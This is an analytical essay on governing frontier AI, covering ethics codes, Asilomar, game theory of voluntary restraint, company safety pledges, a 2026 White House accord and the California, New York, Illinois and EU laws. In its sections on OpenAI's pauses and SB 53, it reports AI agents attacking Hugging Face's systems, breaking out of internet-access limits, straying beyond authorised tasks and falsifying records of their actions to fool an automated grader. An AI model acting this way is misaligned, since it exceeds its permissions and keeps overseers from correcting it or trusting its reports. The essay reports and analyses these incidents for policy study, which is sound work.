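Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Private companies issued 19 of them, slightly more than government agencies did. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

The agreement was largely about words. In some documents, transparency meant publishing source code, while in others it meant explaining how a company uses data or what its system can't do. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, whereas companies mostly suggested technical solutions, which leave the company in charge instead of letting an auditor find fault with it.

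OpenAI's 2018 charter, one of the 84 documents, was more specific than most. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified and how close they were. Google's principles, also among the 84, ruled out AI for weapons. Google adopted them in 2018 after employees protested its work for the Pentagon, and removed the ban on weapons in February 2025.

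Medicine also relies on broad principles, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that they work there because of four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient, while AI companies owe theirs mainly to shareholders. Doctors can draw on centuries of debate about good practice. They also have proven ways to put principles into practice, such as ethics committees and detailed hospital policies. Patients can sue negligent doctors and medical boards can take away their licences, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional society can go on working.

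Medicine adopted its modern research rules in response to the experiments of Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt points out that AI development hasn't gone through comparable moments. AI ethics may therefore eventually mature in how it handles ordinary harms. But no profession can learn from a failure that kills everybody, which was Bostrom's objection to trial and error.

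Developers of frontier models could probably agree on common standards if they wanted to, because only a handful of companies train these models and they hire from the same small pool of researchers. Mittelstadt expected standards to be hard to write for AI in general, because its developers come from many disciplines and build systems for very different purposes. The lack of sanctions is harder to fix. He cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour at work, but that codes helped when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. One of his proposals is to license the developers of high-risk AI, which would require a law.

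### Testing a code on software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer.

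About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas between people who had seen the code of ethics and people who had not, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

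The experiment is only limited evidence against codes. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants reported what they would do, without a real boss to answer to or a salary to lose. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. There was no penalty for ignoring the code, so the result doesn't count against the enforced codes that Mittelstadt thinks can work. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code.

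Knowing about a real scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that the news changed anyone's mind. But if it did, the attack on Hugging Face might make AI developers more cautious than any list of principles has.

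### The 1975 meeting at Asilomar

Molecular biology offers the best case for self-restraint. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the new DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to continue after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, a new method made it possible to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers.

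*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed the moratorium, even scientists who disagreed with it. In February 1975, scientists from around the world met with lawyers, journalists and officials at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They ended the moratorium and recommended safety guidelines in its place. Three eminent biologists, including James Watson, voted against the organisers' document, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the guidelines.

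Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising research for months without a law requiring it, but not that their precautions would have been enough if the danger had been as great as they feared.

Several things that AI developers lack helped recombinant DNA researchers follow their guidelines, and the most important was the source of their funding. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its support, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, who mostly want them to go faster.

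According to Quartz, Berg stressed that most of the biologists worked in public institutions and could meet and speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. Still, the biologists had something to lose. At an earlier meeting in 1973, described in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress. He thought people who believed in their mission to control cancer should accept some risk. In 1977 a team racing to clone the gene for rat insulin at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and repeated the work.

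The scientists also worried about what would happen if they did nothing. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they feared public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Pathogen Security* concludes that the scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. If that is right, the possibility of a law helped restrain them even though no law existed. AI companies have less reason to act early if they expect the government not to regulate them.

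Finally, the request covered only three types of experiment, and a biologist could easily tell whether hers was one of them. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the conference agenda, which probably made agreement easier. AI developers can't tell from a promise to develop AI responsibly when they should stop, but they could agree on something as clear as the biologists' request, such as a limit on the computing power used for training.

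The NIH could not use its funding to restrain private companies that took none of it, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own law on recombinant DNA research in 1977. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules in Greater Boston helped the biotechnology industry to operate there, and the area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world. On this account, the voluntary moratorium gave people time to write binding rules.

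### When a promise is worth keeping

An AI company that stops while its competitors continue may lose its place in the market, whereas a biologist who observed the moratorium lost only a few months. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, helps explain when companies can keep a promise to hold back despite this pressure.

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, can each hold back or race. In each cell below, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does. The numbers are invented. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

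| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Promises don't help, because each company would break its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

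The second table shows an assurance game, in which racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4 and holding back together is worth 4 instead of 3.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to hold back as long as B does too. It still wants to race if B races, so everything depends on what it expects. If q is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back when

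4q > 3q + (1 − q)

which means when q is more than one half. A promise can help here, and so can inspections, because both give A a reason to think that B will hold back.

Voluntary restraint is harder to sustain among more companies. Suppose one company that races is enough to ruin things for those that hold back, and each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise. A company with five rivals has about a 59% chance that all of them will keep their promises, so it should hold back. With eight rivals, the chance falls to about 43%, and it should race. An agreement among a few American companies could therefore collapse when several Chinese developers catch up, even if every company is as trustworthy as before.

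Whether developers are closer to an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous their executives believe AI is. Racing is less attractive to an executive who thinks it might kill everyone. An executive who puts that risk at 20% may see an assurance game, while a rival who puts it at 0.12% sees a prisoner's dilemma. The rival will race, and the worried executive, knowing this, will race too.

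A penalty can change the first game. With a penalty of 2 for racing, a company would get 2 by racing alone and −1 by racing against another racer, so holding back would be better in both cases. The penalty could be a fine, or the loss of customers or staff if they found out and cared enough to leave. Companies that release one model after another can also punish a racer by racing in the next round, but that threat doesn't work on a company that expects its next model to win the race permanently.

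### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic once pledged in its safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge. Under the new version of the framework, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

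A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. In both tables, holding back against a racer gives the worst result. But the promise that fits an assurance game is to pause if rivals pause too. A pledge that applies only to a company with a large lead lapses in a close race, when the pressure to skip safety work is greatest. Anthropic also needed no outsider's permission to change its promise, so the original pledge held only as long as the company chose to keep it.

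OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence for self-restraint. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The following month, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

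Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. Anthropic, too, halted some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

The prisoner's dilemma does not describe the industry perfectly, or the pauses would not have happened. However, OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that breaks into other companies' computers is hard to sell and could lead to expensive lawsuits. The pauses therefore show that a company may stop when a danger threatens its own business. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that seemed distant or would mostly harm other people.

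They also came late, after an attack that OpenAI's own policies had not prevented, even though its staff had seen warning signs. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether that confidence was justified. It would be more impressive if a company paused before any incident and stayed paused while a rival pulled ahead.

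### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is not a law, and Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

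The accord covers training as well as deployment, so if OpenAI had followed it carefully in July, somebody might have noticed the agents' message boards sooner. But the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as it intended. The commitments also contain no deadline, penalty or duty to publish the auditor's findings.

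Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells AI assurance services.

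An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid can affect their honesty. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe how, for about half of the factories in their study, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could adopt this system voluntarily, but a regulator in Gujarat could punish factories that failed, and the accord gives nobody that power.

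Most of the official follow-up has concerned the government itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary from late October, describes an order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its announced tasks don't include checking whether the six companies are keeping their promises.

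Without such checks, each company must guess what the others are doing, and in an assurance game a pessimistic guess is enough to restart the race. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated verification, so that people can check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, Chinese companies that have not signed the White House accord. The report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In the other countries, a company could break its promises without its rivals finding out.

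According to the accord itself, turning its steps into laws or regulations may make sense as the technology develops. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, US states have a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety.

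## What binding law requires and what it leaves out

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so some of the companies' voluntary promises now have legal force there. The European Union also has binding rules for the most capable models, and laws much like California's take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Frontier AI is therefore subject to some enforceable rules aimed at catastrophic harm. But these laws mostly require companies to plan, test, report and disclose, and none requires a company to prove that a model is safe before training it.

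The United States has no mandatory federal framework. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes a voluntary White House scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The government can still act forcefully, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. This power differs from a safety rule because companies don't know beforehand what they must do to avoid such an order, and a president who dislikes regulation need not issue one.

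Many other governments have an office responsible for AI but little ability to check a model. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing AI systems, verifying compliance and holding anyone accountable.

### Acting before, during or after development

A government can ban a technology or require a licence before anyone builds it, as it does with nuclear reactors. It can allow development but impose duties along the way, such as tests, incident reports and audits. Or it can wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay.

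Licensing would let a regulator stop a dangerous training run before it began, and would put the burden of proof on the developer. But somebody has to decide what counts as a safe training run. This is harder than checking a reactor design, where engineers have decades of experience to draw on, because nobody can reliably predict from a training plan everything a model will be able to do. Duties during development require less foresight, though the company usually still decides whether to go ahead. Liability requires the least foresight, since a court looks at harm that has already happened.

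Liability works well for moderate harms, but less well when the damage could exceed what a company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a careless release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the company would pay $10 million on average, so it has a reason to spend $5 million on a precaution that removes the risk. But if a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, while the company's expected bill is at most $5 billion because it can't pay more than it owns. It would lose money by spending $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent five times that much expected harm to others.

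A company's expected liability for causing human extinction is zero, because nobody would be left to sue. Its executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that doesn't come from the law.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. For example, if a kind of accident is 100 times as likely as a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of uncompensated damage, the company should pay an extra $100 billion for each such accident. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe leaves no one able to collect. But a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, and experts can't agree on that probability. And $100 billion would bankrupt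 most companies, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

Some legislators want less liability. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed to protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A merely careless developer could then avoid paying. The frontier model law that Illinois passed leaves other liability in place, although only the state can sue over a breach of the law itself.

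David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to time regulation well. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they could easily correct later.

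Existential danger makes this dilemma much worse, because nobody can undo an extinction if regulation comes too late. That is a reason to act early, but lawmakers would still know too little to be sure of writing good rules. California's law has a modest safeguard against this. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. A legislature could also pass a licensing law now that would apply only once tests showed a specified dangerous ability. This would let it decide while companies were still easy to regulate, without burdening them before there was evidence of danger.

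### The four laws compared

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates many uses of AI and sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The American laws cover only frontier models. The table draws on the EU act and the texts of California's SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act (the amending bill from the New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

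| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Definition of catastrophe | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; no minimum number of deaths | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
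| Loss of control | A recital lists control problems among possible systemic risks | Counts if a model evades control and contributes to harm on the scale above | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents without undue delay | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
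| Internal use | Disputed for models that a company never sells | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | Same as California | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

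The American laws are similar because later states copied California. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she thought the original bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, and that the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's SB 53.

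New York weakened its RAISE Act during final negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits independent audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal. The bill the legislature first passed also banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text does not. California had likewise adopted a weaker law, SB 53, after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out.

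A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million in fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which such a company takes in about every 26 minutes. A fine that small may still matter, because a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and strengthen private lawsuits. But the fine is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a major model a month early.

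The American fines for breaking these reporting and framework rules also apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing wouldn't need a safety framework. It would have to report critical incidents, but would face no such fine for failing to do so.

### Training and internal use

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and parts of it apply before a model's release. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

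Whether OpenAI had to report the attack as a critical safety incident is much less clear, and a lawyer could argue either side. The attack killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The only category that might fit covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify records of their actions, but mostly to fool an automated grader. The category also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so this exclusion may not apply.

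The legislature caused some of this difficulty on purpose. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it can also exclude near misses, which are often the most useful warnings a regulator can get. If the attack did count, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California, about two weeks after connecting its agents to the attack. Under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, the deadline would have been 23 July.

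No American state requires approval before a training run. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but includes nothing about whether the model is safe. Companies must publish reports on new models only when they make the models available to others, so a company could use a very capable model internally for a year without publishing a report.

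The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the European Commission, in its guidelines, treats the systemic-risk duties as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. Lawyers can dispute what this means for a model that its developer never sells. One of the act's recitals says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but recitals are explanatory passages with no binding force of their own.

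### Fifty people and eight billion

The threshold of 50 deaths is a minimum, so it also covers an AI system that would kill everyone. A low threshold is sensible because a company that prepares for smaller disasters may also prevent larger ones. But the duties are the same for every risk above the threshold. A company must assess a risk to 8.2 billion people under the same framework as a risk to 51, with the same maximum fine.

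Other parts of the American definition exclude some existential catastrophes. The harm must come from a single incident, which rules out the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh described and a gradual loss of influence over forty years. The harm must consist of death, serious injury or property damage, and a permanent dictatorship might need none of these on a large scale. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A model that evades human control counts only if it also contributes to enough death or damage. The EU's definition covers more because it includes harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, which can build up slowly and without deaths.

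The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". A developer who agreed with the sceptics that AI has a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe might call that risk immaterial. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.12% chance would amount to nearly ten million expected deaths. The laws don't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, so the developer makes the first judgement and a court might never review it.

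### Who checks the companies

California's SB 53 relies heavily on companies to report honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law makes whistleblowers a more dependable source by protecting employees who work on critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. Insiders may well know things that a regulator doesn't, since OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

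Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, an auditor with relevant expertise must examine each developer every year, with access to unredacted documents. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

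The audit tests whether a company has complied with the law and followed its framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, under which a company must disclose the facts about an investment but the government doesn't judge whether it is a good one. The comparison is apt, but people who learn that a model is risky can't opt out of the risk the way investors can by keeping their money. The company also still picks and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when auditors were reporting false readings.

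A company can also rewrite its framework. All three states allow major changes if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, SB 53 therefore did not in itself prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. Publicity may discourage some changes, but a company under pressure from a rival can cite that pressure as its justification.

### Whether international law already requires more

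*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. It bases this obligation on the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to avoid killing them.

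The article finds that no existing legal instrument directly addresses existential danger from AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024, but its drafters kept the principles very general and did not address extinction. The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems safely, which isn't the same as preventing a powerful model from escaping control. The criticism is mostly fair, although the act's recital on control problems and American laws that mention models evading control deal with part of the threat.

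The legal status of precaution is disputed. In a 1998 case about hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general rule of international law. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend in that direction. The United States, where most leading AI developers are based, has long resisted treating precaution as a binding principle.

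The argument from the right to life is stronger. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted that right as covering reasonably foreseeable threats, including ones from private companies. By comparison, when the International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, it could rely on decades of agreed science. Experts dispute whether extinction through AI is reasonably foreseeable.

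Even if the duty exists, it probably requires reasonable effort rather than any particular law. A government could claim to have met it with a disclosure law like California's, or argue that faster AI development protects life by helping to cure diseases. And no court could compel the United States or China to regulate. The argument is therefore most useful to diplomats negotiating a treaty, and to lawyers in countries whose courts apply human rights law.

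### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners think disclosure and audits are the wrong kind of remedy. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which he defines as fully autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. He would let other AI development continue, including for science and defence.

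Miotti argues for a ban rather than a slowdown because he thinks slowing down would only delay the same uncontrollable systems a little. His argument holds only if the extra time wouldn't help anyone learn to control them. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, a delay is valuable because safety research makes progress during it. In his longer article for Persuasion, Miotti answers that no technical solution is in sight and that AI is improving far faster than people's understanding of it.

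In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath endorses a call for a less permanent measure, a halt to the work until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. He thinks even the great powers have a reason to agree, since none of them wants to lose control of its own military systems. That is true, but a government may expect to keep control itself and fear only that a rival will build superintelligence first.

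The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. A July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of large AI companies was weaker. It called on the US government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*.

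A ban on uncontrollable AI would need to limit something inspectors can measure before a system proves uncontrollable, such as the computing power used in training. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes such a limit easier to enforce than most. But it would become less effective as training methods improved. If training became twice as efficient every year, after five years a developer could stay under the limit and still produce a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing power when the limit was set. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would affect more and more ordinary AI.

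Countries might also cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous programme after signing it. A treaty on superintelligence would need the verification that the biological treaty lacks. Miotti wants countries to deter violations as well as inspect for them, which raises the question of what they would risk to stop a secret project.

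### The case against new binding rules

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The same systems that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and a ban would prevent both. AI might also help with asteroids, climate change or failing electricity grids. This is a good objection to banning AI in general, but a weaker one to banning only superintelligence, unless vaccines require systems that nobody can control. The reply also supports clear government standards and says independent experts should test and approve the more powerful systems. Its position is therefore stricter than current American law, even though it opposes a ban.

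President Trump objects to any AI rules. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile account, reports that when a journalist asked him in September about slowing or regulating AI, he answered that the US was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins." He later said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Berliner Zeitung reports that he also claims his government already has enormous criminal and regulatory powers over the industry.

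The action against Anthropic's models in June shows that he has some power, but export controls deal with who may use a technology, and it isn't clear they would have prevented a badly secured test inside an American company. Criminal law is also a poor fit when an AI agent breaks into a computer and no person intended it to. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or a yearly audit takes hardly any time from development, so there is little reason to think either would help Chinese companies, though a rule that slowed American companies a great deal could.

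Vice President JD Vance raised a different worry when he called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Established companies can often afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor, so they may welcome rules for selfish reasons. Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small companies, as the American states have largely done with their $500 million revenue threshold. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. Vance isn't opposed to all restraint. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

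### After the November 2026 elections

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the midterm elections have made major federal action on AI more likely. By his count, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing against the Republicans, so the result isn't a clear mandate to regulate it. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

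Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, four Republicans would be enough. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the bill would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Some prominent Republicans, such as Senator Josh Hawley, already want Congress to act. But Wiblin thinks a bill weak enough to win this many votes might not be very useful.

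He sees several ways around a veto. Some measures might attract large majorities in both parties, such as protecting models from theft by foreign governments or requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Legislators could attach others to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate can reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Both chambers can make company staff answer questions under oath, for example about which models they are training. Hearings could provide some of the knowledge that Collingridge thought early regulators lack, though they don't restrict anyone.

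Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who said in November that action "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the current Congress has only weeks left, and any bills it hasn't passed by early January will lapse, so the new Congress will have to reintroduce them.

A federal law might not add to what the states require. Congress can override state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal disclosure rule modelled on California's would apply nationwide, but if it displaced state law, it could also end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

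Wiblin doubts that Congress will gather enough votes for strong rules without another shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face. He therefore wants people to draft careful legislation now, to have ready when politicians suddenly want to act. This is a practical response to Collingridge's dilemma, provided people can recover from the next shock.
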